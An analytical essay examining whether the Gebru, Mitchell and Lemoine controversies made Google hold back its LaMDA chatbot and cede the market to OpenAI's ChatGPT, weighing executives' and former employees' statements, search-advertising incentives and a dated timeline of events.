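# Did ethics controversies make Google too cautious and let OpenAI win chatbots?

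## The story and the events behind it

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that converses in writing, to the public for free. Google had invented much of the technology behind it. Reporters and Google's own employees asked why Google had still not opened its own chatbot, LaMDA, to the general public, when it had demonstrated it on stage eighteen months earlier.

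One explanation that spread over the following months was that three ethics controversies at Google between 2020 and 2022 had made its executives so nervous about bad publicity that they held LaMDA back while OpenAI took the market. Google parted with Timnit Gebru and then Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of its AI ethics research team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of programs like LaMDA. It later dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

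In the strong version of the story, the controversies delayed Google's chatbot, and the delay lost Google the market. A weaker version is that they only added to a caution Google already had for other reasons. Anyone who holds the strong version has to show that Google would have launched sooner without the controversies, and that an earlier launch would have changed who won.

### Language models, LaMDA and ChatGPT

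A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. The software running it picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose. Most large language models use the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

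Developers turn a language model into a good chatbot by training it further on dialogue and on people's judgements of its replies. OpenAI trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people rate highly. ChatGPT was easy to use and could discuss nearly anything. More than a million people used it in its first five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

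Language models are trained to predict likely text, and nothing in that process checks whether a sentence is true. A false sentence can be as likely as a true one, especially on subjects with little training text. Researchers call the resulting inventions "hallucinations". Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, told The Wall Street Journal that the models were like a child who feels obliged to answer and so makes up something plausible. The Journal's March 2023 report also ran at Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In the same report, people who had used tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

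LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) grew out of Meena, a chatbot that the Google engineer Daniel De Freitas began as a side project. Google described Meena in a research paper in January 2020 but never released the chatbot. It trained Meena on 40 billion words of social-media conversation, and the largest LaMDA model on 1.56 trillion words of documents and dialogue. That model had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Human raters also labelled replies for sense, interest and safety, and Google trained the model on those labels. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented LaMDA in May 2021 with two prerecorded conversations, in which the model played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. From August 2022 Google let a limited number of people try restricted versions through an app called AI Test Kitchen. LaMDA also powered Bard, Google's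 answer to ChatGPT, which the company announced in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

### The three controversies

Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division. In 2020 Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and four others, most of them at Google. A "stochastic parrot" is a model that strings words together by probability without grasping what they mean.

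In December 2020, MIT Technology Review summarised the draft in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. Its authors warned that training ever larger models uses a lot of electricity and money, which favours rich organisations. They argued that nobody can properly audit training datasets that large, so abusive language gets in and the speech of communities with little presence online gets left out. They thought the pursuit of larger models was drawing effort away from models that might actually understand language. They also warned that the models' fluent text makes people easy to fool.

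Little of this was new. As Fortune (2020) pointed out, OpenAI's own 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 had a substantial section on some of the same problems of bias and environmental harm.

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. In late November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and several team members' names from it by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had instructions to read her a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, but not to send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document offered no specific edits. It described the paper as too bleak about the technology and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls.

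On 1 December Gebru offered Kacholia a deal. She would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once her team was settled. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected the deal and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of her email to the list as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

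Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google has maintained that she resigned. Both accounts rest on the same emails, in which she conditionally offered to resign at a later date and Google accepted the offer but not the later date. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest within days.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, defended the decision. He told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given Google only a day to review it. But Simonite reports that the paper had already passed internal review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

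Dean's part in the dispute is one reason people later connected it to his comments about chatbots. In December 2022, he and Pichai told employees that the company had to move conservatively because of "reputational risk", the chance that a product's errors would damage public trust in the company, as The Independent reported in *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean had earlier used a similar phrase when he admitted that the Gebru episode gave his division a "reputational hit", but that was about the treatment of a researcher rather than a chatbot's answers.

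The Gebru dispute also didn't concern a launch. Her managers wanted a less pessimistic paper, which suggests that the ethicists hadn't scared them away from their own technology. If the episode made Google more cautious about LaMDA, it was because of the uproar that followed, not because Gebru's side won the argument.

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's removal, and she wrote a script to search her company email for notes on incidents of discrimination. In January 2021 Google suspended her access, saying the search had set off an internal security system. It fired her on 19 February for what it said were breaches of its code of conduct and security policies. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, Google said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's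 union had said it was concerned that the suspension was retaliation for her activism and her support of Gebru. By the time of her firing, Google had put its AI ethics teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and that May it promised to double the group's size.

The Lemoine affair came more than a year later. Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, had long conversations with LaMDA about its own nature and concluded that it was a person with feelings. On 11 June 2022 The Washington Post published his claim, and he published a transcript. Google had already placed him on paid leave for leaking confidential information, trying to hire a lawyer to represent the chatbot, and speaking to members of a congressional committee about allegedly unethical conduct at the company, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn,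 2022). Google said it had investigated the claim and found it baseless. It dismissed him on 22 July for breaking its employment and data-security policies.

Almost all AI researchers sided with Google. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of language models, called Lemoine's claim of sentience "nonsense on stilts". A model that has learned from human dialogue will produce human-sounding dialogue, including dialogue about having feelings. Within a week of its story, the Post published an opinion piece by Gebru and Mitchell, *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022), which presented Lemoine as an example of what they had predicted. Kahn suspected that the story would have had less "oxygen" if Google had not already forced the two out. This is some support for treating the three episodes as one run of bad publicity, in which each made the next more newsworthy.

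### Who made the link

The first explanations of Google's absence did not attribute it to the controversies. In December 2022, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* blamed Google's concern for its reputation, chatbots' confident errors, and the difficulty of fitting advertisements into a conversation. The article mentions Lemoine only as the man who made LaMDA famous and as a witness to its quality. On 1 February 2023, O'Brien's *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* mentioned the ousted researchers and the fired engineer when describing Google's caution, but did not present them as the reason for it.

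A week later, Nieva, Konrad and Cai made this link in Forbes, where they inferred that a series of controversies "likely caused the company to move more cautiously". Their list included the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, as well as Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract that Google's employees protested against in 2018. The two former Google managers they cited pointed to a different controversy. They named the backlash against Duplex, a 2018 demonstration of an AI that phoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a machine, as one of many factors that slowed Google down.

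Mitchell made the connection herself in the same article, saying that Google had once been on a path to dominate the conversation about chatbots and that its shortsighted decisions had left it with "so much concern about any kind of pushback". Her account comes closest to the strong form of the claim among those from people with first-hand knowledge of the events. But she had been out of the company for two years, had been a party to the dispute, and named no launch that it had stopped. Lemoine, however, has claimed that his concerns helped to halt a release in 2022.

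In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal report linked Google's caution to years of controversy, citing current and former employees, which makes it better sourced than the Forbes version. Other writers then repeated the claim less carefully. In *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution*, Hummel wrote that the controversies had made Google wary and that Google had fallen far behind. Together these claims come close to the strong form of the argument. He offered no evidence beyond the Journal's reporting, and he misdescribed the Gebru case as a firing over claims that Google's AI was racially biased.

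A political version of the story appeared a year later. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees said Google had squandered its lead in AI by giving in to an activist faction among the staff. The most prominent of these former employees, the investor Shaun Maguire, worked at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, so he left before any of the three controversies. Ethics staff remember nearly the opposite. In a Bloomberg investigation that Insurance Journal ran as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), more than a dozen current and former employees called the ousting of Gebru and Mitchell a turning point, and people who worked on ethics said they felt discouraged and feared for their jobs afterwards. The same reporters found that product teams tended to blame Google's public commitment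 to ethics when asked why the company was slow. Both accounts can be true, since a company can weaken its ethics staff and still worry about its image, but only the product teams' complaint supports the story.

The two women at the centre of the affair explain Google's delay differently. Gebru thinks Google was slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2023. In her view, the people warning of harm never had any power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

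The strong form is rare in print. Most writers published the weak form, or listed Google's scandals alongside its late product, from which readers could infer the strong form.

### Four claims in one

The story combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. One is that in 2022 Google's LaMDA could have done for the public roughly what ChatGPT did. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* calls LaMDA equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better, while a Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product.

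Another explanation is that Google could have launched a chatbot but chose not to because it feared harm to users or to its own reputation.

The causal claim is that the ethics controversies produced all or much of that caution, but there are serious rival explanations. US Justice Department lawyers argued at Google's antitrust trial that the company held back the technology for fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023). A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) blamed the slowness on layers of management and a habit of ignoring any idea too small to become a billion-dollar business.

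The last claim is that the delay let OpenAI win. It assumes that OpenAI did win and that Google could have prevented this by launching sooner.

The strong form of the story is true only if all four claims are. For the weak form, it is enough that Google was cautious and that the ethics controversies were part of the reason. That would still be true even if LaMDA had been a poor product and Google had long since caught up.

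## What people at Google have said

The claim about caution has the best evidence of the four, because Google's leaders have made it themselves. Jeff Dean, Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin have all said that Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT and thought it too risky to release. They and former employees differ on what else held it back, and few of them mention the ethics controversies.

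### The December 2022 meeting

About two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's executives took questions from staff at an all-hands meeting. The question employees rated highest was whether Google had missed an opportunity, according to Windows Central's *Google won't make a competitor to Microsoft Azure-powered ChatGPT*, which relayed a CNBC report of the meeting.

Dean and Pichai said Google had similar technology but had more to lose if it went wrong. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* quotes Dean as saying the company was "moving more conservatively than a small startup".

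The "reputational risk" he described was largely the risk of being wrong. He said factual accuracy was important for anything like a search engine, and named bias, toxicity and safety as concerns for other uses. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* also quotes him as saying that some models "make stuff up" when they are unsure of an answer. According to Gizmodo, the executives worried that people who saw Google's chatbot make mistakes would trust its other products less. OpenAI had no search engine to protect, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, could tell the public that it was "a mistake to be relying on" ChatGPT "for anything important right now". Google could not comfortably have said that about a product carrying its name.

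Neither man presented the delay as permanent. Dean said Google wanted to bring language models out from "under the covers", where it had been using them. As an example of this earlier use, The Independent cites Google's search engine, which used technology from LaMDA's development to recognise when someone might need personal help and point them to organisations that offer it. Pichai said 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for conversational AI.

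Neither Dean nor Pichai mentions Gebru, Mitchell or Lemoine in the remarks these outlets quote. The Independent's reporter recalled Lemoine's claim as a "minor scandal", and BGR's reporter noted that Google's AI projects had met plenty of pushback over the years. Readers could easily mistake this background, which the journalists supplied, for part of the executives' explanation.

Their silence doesn't prove much, though. Dean had defended Gebru's removal while many employees were protesting against it, so he was unlikely to tell the same workforce that the fallout had lost Google the chatbot market. Gebru's team may also have influenced how he thought about bias and toxicity, since her paper warned about abusive language in training data. But people at Google could already see from Microsoft's Tay in 2016 that chatbots can be offensive.

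### What the leaders said later

Dean gave a fuller answer in February 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Google's staff had been using Meena internally before ChatGPT came out, and many enjoyed chatting with it over lunch during the pandemic. But the company looked at the technology "from a search perspective". A search engine should ideally be right every time, and these models fell far short of that. They also produced offensive responses, and Google wanted to work on that until it was comfortable with a release. Dean said the company "didn't quite appreciate" how useful a chatbot could be for tasks people don't use a search engine for, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text.

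That last point is about misjudging demand, which is different from caution. If Google undervalued chatbots, even a moderate risk would have seemed not worth taking, and a company with no scandals might have made the same choice. The admission also deserves more weight than the rest of Dean's answer, because it is less flattering to admit failing to see what a product was for than to say one was careful about accuracy. He still defended the outcome, saying only that "maybe" Google would have liked to release a chatbot earlier.

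Brin was blunter in All-In Summit's *In conversation with Sergey Brin* (2024), an unscheduled appearance at a podcast's conference that September. He said Google had essentially invented these models and then been "too timid to deploy them". He thought Google had good reasons for this, since the models make mistakes and say embarrassing things, and the company had more to lose as it grew. But he also thought a company had to accept some embarrassment in return for a technology this powerful.

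Brin's claim that Google lost out through timidity also supported his case for being bolder now. He had come back to work on AI at Google almost every day, and the interviewer had just repeated a story in which he overruled engineers who wanted to hold back a code-writing feature until it stopped making mistakes. Brin didn't remember the details but said he wasn't surprised. He had also been less involved in the company during the years in question, so he may be describing decisions that others made.

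In December 2025, in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), a public conversation at Stanford University, Sergey Brin said Google "for sure messed up" by not taking the Transformer seriously enough when its researchers published it, and by not investing enough in the computing power to build larger models. He then said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and later in the same answer he returned to the underinvestment. Writers who quote the remark about being scared tend to leave out the other mistakes he described.

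Brin's second explanation, underinvestment, fits poorly with the claim that ethics controversies made Google too cautious. He dates the underinvestment from about 2017, three years before Google parted with Gebru. Underfunding would also have produced a weaker chatbot, however willing executives were to take risks.

Pichai spoke about LaMDA in October 2025 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said that the chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that Google hadn't got it to the point where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He thought that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later. He mentioned Lemoine, though not by name, as the engineer whose belief that the chatbot was sentient had made it famous, but he didn't say that the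 affair had delayed anything.

Pichai's phrase "okay with Google" could reflect the controversies, since he was describing what the public would accept from Google in particular, and a run of scandals could have made people less forgiving. But he may only have meant that people expect Google to be accurate. He also said ChatGPT's launch had excited him because "the window had shifted", meaning that people would now accept a product like this. In December 2022, TheWrap had similarly predicted that ChatGPT would draw criticism that would otherwise have been aimed at Google, and that its errors would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots.

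All of these statements came after ChatGPT had succeeded, and the verdict that Google was "too timid" depends on that success. If the public had turned on ChatGPT as it had on Tay, the same executives could have called the same decisions prudent. At least one statement predates ChatGPT, so its success couldn't have influenced what Google said. When Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, two of its vice presidents wrote that their "highest priority" with such technologies was to minimise the risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. This shows that Google didn't make up the caution afterwards as an excuse. But the statement comes from a corporate blog post written five months after Gebru's removal, and companies say such things whatever their reasons.

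### What former staff said

Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager of the chatbot that became LaMDA, has repeatedly attributed Google's caution to concern for its reputation. In December 2022 he told TheWrap that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation". In October 2023 he told Big Technology that public relations was "always top of mind for leaders" and that Tay's failure had been a lingering concern for the project. He said OpenAI mostly didn't care about public relations, released what it considered reasonable and then worked with its users. Nemade was convinced that Google would have kept holding back the technology if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act, which is hard to reconcile with Pichai's "few months".

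Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so his account is good evidence that Google was cautious before the controversies were over. He wasn't on the project to see whether it became more cautious afterwards.

Noam Shazeer helped invent the Transformer and worked on LaMDA with Daniel De Freitas. The two left Google in late 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company. In April 2023, in *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (Guo, 2023), a podcast host brought up the engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient, and Shazeer replied that he had left before that happened. When the host asked why Google hadn't released the chatbot, Shazeer said large companies have concerns about launching "products that can say anything". He guessed that it came down to how much a company was risking against how much it had to gain. That September, in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023),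 he said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

Shazeer had a reason to exaggerate Google's caution. He was running a startup, Character.AI, and his pitch was that startups could release what large companies couldn't. Elad Gil, one of the podcast's hosts, had invested in it, and so had the venture capital firm where Sarah Wang, who conducted the other interview, worked. But Shazeer had no obvious reason to hide the cause of Google's caution. He had spent the year after Gebru's removal working at Google, frustrated that he couldn't get LaMDA released. If the uproar over her had stopped the release, he was well placed to notice. The hosts gave him an easy opening to say so, but he talked about large companies in general.

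Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and now runs AI at Microsoft. According to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he recalled that everyone at Google had tried LaMDA and that about half were "brutal skeptics" who said it would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search, and Suleyman was among those "desperate to try and ship it". He left to found another AI company several months before ChatGPT came out. Like Shazeer, he has since competed with Google, and he benefits from appearing to have been right early. But the sceptics' objections, as he describes them, sound like ordinary concerns about a flawed product, and he doesn't say they feared another scandal.

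The former staff are better witnesses on this point than the executives. Even if the controversies had been decisive, Dean and Pichai would have had good reason not to mention them. Shazeer and Suleyman had much less reason to keep quiet, and they didn't mention the controversies either.

### The search business

Suleyman's sceptics treated two different worries about search as one. They feared that a bad chatbot might make people trust Google less, and that a good one might answer questions so well that people stopped clicking on advertisements. Google could reduce the first worry by making LaMDA more accurate, but that would make the second worse.

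Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned in 2022. Google is paid when someone clicks on an advertisement beside the search results, and a single written answer leaves less space for advertisements and less reason to click. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said on a podcast quoted by TheWrap that Google doesn't inherently want people to "just get the answer to every problem".

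In January 2023 The Washington Post interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. Employees said that colleagues had been sending memos for years about putting chat into search, and that they understood why the company hesitated. Chat answers would leave less space for advertising, and Google might be liable if an answer it gave directly turned out to be harmful or plagiarised. A former Google AI researcher said the company didn't want the responsibility of giving people one authoritative answer. Other websites would also lose visitors if Google summarised their pages, and one person told the Journal that executives had insisted on using the technology in a way that didn't upset website owners.

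Dean, Brin and Pichai talk about the first worry, that a chatbot would embarrass Google. In the statements above, none of them says that Google held LaMDA back to protect its advertising. But the US Justice Department was suing Google over its search monopoly for much of this time, and its lawyers could have quoted any executive who said so. It is therefore hard to tell from the executives' statements how much the advertising mattered, but the employees' accounts make it likely that it mattered somewhat.

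Gebru's explanation, that Google lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, fits both worries. She told the Post that ChatGPT might have changed this, because Google could now see chatbots as a threat to its main business and decide the risk was worth taking. This is an informed guess, since Gebru had been outside the company for two years and was on bad terms with its management. Her account also gives her own team no part in the delay, because she says the people warning of harm never had any power.

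Google's next actions support her. It announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release and told the Journal that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. The controversies were still almost as recent as they had been in November, so if they had left executives afraid, a competitor was enough to overcome that fear.

### The evidence for the controversies

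The best support for the story is two sentences in the Journal's March 2023 report. Its reporters wrote that Google's cautious approach was shaped by years of controversy, "from internal arguments over bias and accuracy" to the public firing of a staffer who claimed its AI was sentient. They wrote that those episodes "left executives wary" of what public AI demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and search-advertising business.

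This is a direct statement about cause from people with some access to the company. The reporters attribute it to "current and former employees and others familiar with the company", but don't say how many there were, how senior they were, or whether any were present when executives turned down a launch. An engineer who heard a rumour about why LaMDA was stuck and a vice president who helped to block it would both count as "current and former employees". Anonymity lets people say what Dean couldn't say at an all-hands meeting, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether they were reporting a conversation or offering a theory.

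The list of episodes is less specific than the retellings suggest, and only the Lemoine affair is identifiable in it. "Internal arguments over bias and accuracy" probably includes the Gebru dispute, but the reporters describe that dispute much further down, without saying that it affected a launch. They don't mention Mitchell's firing. They do write that after Gebru left, Dean "took pains to show Google remained invested in responsible AI development". This could plausibly have made a launch harder, because a company that had just been accused of silencing a critic of language models would look terrible if its own language model started insulting people. The reporters don't spell out that explanation or attribute it to anyone.

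The reasons reported for particular refusals are different. Nemade said Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of the early chatbot because it didn't meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI Principles. People who knew of Shazeer and De Freitas's later efforts said executives gave the two men a similar reason at least once. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". None of these accounts shows that worry about scandal made the reviews stricter, though it could have.

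The Post's interviews support a more modest version of the claim. Its reporters found that some of the frustration inside Google came from a sense that the company never released its most advanced technology for fear of bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias. Gebru's removal would have added to that fear, as would Tay or the backlash against Duplex. One Google employee who worked on AI said that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies. This is closer to the full claim that ethics controversies held Google back, because it makes Google's past the reason it couldn't take the same risk. But Google had been through many controversies, and the employee didn't say which ones mattered.

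Lemoine is the only named insider who links the controversies to a particular launch, and his two accounts give different dates for it. In the Journal's report, he said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2022 but decided against it after his conclusions about the chatbot began causing controversy inside the company. In April 2023 he told Futurism that Google had been on the verge of releasing something in the autumn of 2022 and dropped it "in part because of some of the safety concerns I raised".

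These could be two separate plans, but the reasons differ as well as the dates. Lemoine's job had included testing LaMDA for bias, and he said he had also warned Google about how it might treat people in distress. If those warnings stopped a release, Google's safety testing was working as intended, and no scandal was needed to stop it. Only the May version points to the sentience affair as the cause, and even there Lemoine gives the order of events and leaves readers to infer the link. He is also a poor witness to the autumn decision, because Google had dismissed him by then, and he has an obvious interest in appearing to have influenced the company. Google replied that his concerns lacked merit, which doesn't settle whether it had planned a release in May.

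## The order of events and the comparison with other companies

The order of events is mostly evidence against the idea that the ethics controversies made Google cautious. Google declined to release Meena ten months before it parted with Gebru in December 2020, and it let the first outsiders sign up to try LaMDA, in a very restricted form, less than three months after Lemoine went public. If the controversies had made Google cautious, it should have been more willing to release a chatbot before Gebru left than afterwards.

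| Date | Rules, refusals and launches | Ethics controversies |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay within a day | |
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles | |
| 28 January 2020 | Google presents Meena and declines to release a demo | |
| 2020 or earlier | Google's leaders reject even a limited release of Meena | |
| 2 December 2020 | | Google ends Gebru's employment |
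| 19 February 2021 | | Google fires Mitchell |
| 11 May 2021 | | Google promises to double its AI ethics group |
| 18 May 2021 | Pichai demonstrates LaMDA | |
| Late 2021 | De Freitas and Shazeer leave Google | |
| 11 May 2022 | Google announces LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen | |
| 11 June 2022 | | The Washington Post publishes Lemoine's claim |
| 25 August 2022 | Google opens sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen | |

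### Before Gebru left

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day, after trolls prompted it to call for a race war and suggest that Hitler was right. The failure worried some Google employees while Meena was still secret, according to the Journal report at Fox Business.

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018 in response to an earlier controversy, the employee protests against Project Maven. Among other things, the principles committed the company to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias" and to build and test its AI for safety. Google set up committees to review projects against them and a council of senior executives to decide the hardest cases.

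These committees were turning down profitable work before Gebru left. Reuters (2021) reported that in October 2020 a committee at Google's cloud division voted unanimously against building a system to help a financial firm make lending decisions. The committee thought a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. It had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, although the division expected the market for such systems to grow to billions of dollars a year. In 2020 the executive council also held back new services for reading people's emotions.

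Google was worried about publicity by then, too. Dave and Dastin's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, 2020) described a new "sensitive topics" review, which asked researchers to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis. Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June 2020. About five months later, Gebru's managers objected to her paper, partly because they found it too bleak about language models. So Google's fear of bad publicity came before the Gebru controversy and probably helped cause it.

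The clearest evidence about chatbots is a Google blog post from 28 January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020). It presented Meena as much better than existing chatbots. Human raters judged whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation, and Meena averaged 79%, compared with 86% for people. But Adiwardana and Luong wrote that, because of the challenges of safety and bias, Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo". They said Google might share the trained model with other researchers in the coming months.

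It is harder to date the refusal that Nemade described to the Journal, when Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena. The Journal gives no date, but Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so if he saw the refusal himself, it happened by the end of that year. It probably happened before Gebru left in December, because the Journal's reporters place it before the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and before the dispute over Gebru's paper. Even if the reporters have the order wrong, the January post shows that Google was already withholding Meena for the same reasons.

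### LaMDA in 2021

On 11 May 2021 Google said it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, as Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported. It was probably trying to repair its image. A year later some former members of the team told Tech Brew that they had seen little progress. Some of the growth may have come from regrouping existing staff, since Google described the enlarged team as a consolidation of dozens of teams.

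A week after making that promise, Google played two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at its annual developer conference. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher and critic of the company, argued that teams spend months preparing such announcements, so the plan must have been in place when Google fired Gebru. The Journal's sources said instead that researchers prepared the conversations only days before the conference, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai. If they are right, Pichai chose to present LaMDA while the criticism was still fresh, so he was not afraid of any association with language models. Still, playing recordings is much less risky than letting strangers type whatever they like.

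De Freitas and Shazeer wanted Google to take that risk. They asked the company to let outside researchers use the chatbot, to build it into Google Assistant, and later to release a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives did not release a public demo. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot, and they left in late 2021.

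The Gebru controversy could have caused only the refusals that came after December 2020. The two men's efforts lasted from 2020 into 2021, and the Journal doesn't report which requests executives turned down after that month. Executives reportedly gave the same reason as for Meena, Google's safety and fairness standards, so the reason doesn't show whether the controversy made any difference.

### Lemoine and the May 2022 launch

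Lemoine's claim that the dispute over his conclusions stopped a launch is easier to check, because he named an occasion, Google's conference in May 2022. The Washington Post published his story a month later, but the internal dispute could have started before the conference. He confirmed in Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023) that he had first written up his conversations with LaMDA for colleagues.

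Google's actions at the conference fit Lemoine's account less well. On 11 May, Ghahramani (2022), in *Understanding the world through language*, announced that Google would release its next model, LaMDA 2, through AI Test Kitchen, which it would open gradually to small groups. Lemoine told Mind Matters News that LaMDA 2 was the system he had interviewed. So Google was promising to let outsiders try the system he believed was sentient, at about the time he says the dispute over it stopped a release.

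He could still be right if Google had planned something bolder and settled for AI Test Kitchen. Google was certainly cautious with the app. According to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*, it offered guided demos in which users could name a place and explore it in their imagination, have LaMDA break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk to it about dogs. One of the tools tested how well LaMDA could stay on topic (SiliconANGLE, 2022). But Google had been unwilling to release any demo of Meena two years earlier, so it didn't need a dispute about sentience to restrict LaMDA. It also went ahead with the app in August, a month after dismissing Lemoine, and began extending it to New Zealand in October (Google, 2022).

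Lemoine has given other outlets different dates. In January 2023, in the Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran, he said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022. This may be the autumn release he later described to Futurism. But Google had placed him on leave by 11 June, so he must have learned of the plan before then unless former colleagues kept him informed. If he learned of it before his leave, either Google's executives were still planning a full release after the internal dispute began, or they had made the plan before the dispute and he didn't know whether they had kept it. In the first case, the dispute delayed the release by some months but didn't stop it.

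He gave Futurism a more ordinary explanation for most of the delay. He said Google could have released something like Bard more than two years earlier, but had spent the time making sure that it didn't invent things too often and wasn't biased about race, gender or politics. In 2021 he tested LaMDA for bias as part of a safety effort to decide whether Google could use it in products. By this account, Google was already working towards a release in the year after Gebru left, and safety testing was delaying it well before anyone argued about sentience.

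### How the controversies could have prolonged the caution

Gebru and Mitchell had warned about the dangers of language models, so removing them might be expected to make it easier for Google to launch one, not harder. Emily Bender, who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with them, told The Verge in *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O* that Google had deprived itself of expertise it needed to deal with those dangers. The ethics staff who later spoke to Bloomberg said they felt discouraged after the two had gone. Neither the lost expertise nor the discouragement would have delayed a chatbot.

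The controversies could have delayed Google's chatbot only through fear of publicity. Executives had some grounds for that fear, because reporters kept returning to the old stories when they covered LaMDA. The Verge's article about the LaMDA demonstration was largely about Gebru and Mitchell, and Engadget's headline about even the modest launch of AI Test Kitchen mentioned a "supposedly-sentient chatbot".

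Someone who believes the story can therefore accept that Google was cautious before 2020 but argue that the later episodes prolonged that caution. This version is much more plausible, and Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) partly supports it. Google's top review council considered large language models that year and decided that research could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. Google made this rule within about a year of Gebru's departure, and it applied to the kind of model she had written about.

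The rule may only have formalised what Google was already doing, since its leaders had rejected Meena under the same Principles. OpenAI had also released GPT-3 in 2020, which gave any large company a reason to adopt a policy on language models. In the same document, Google listed changes it had made after "a prominent researcher left". It had revised its review process for research, appointed human resources specialists to handle sensitive departures, enlarged its staff retention team and brought its ethics teams together. The list didn't include the rule on language models. But Google had little reason to say publicly that a scandal had affected its launches, so the omission is only weak evidence that the departure didn't prompt the rule.

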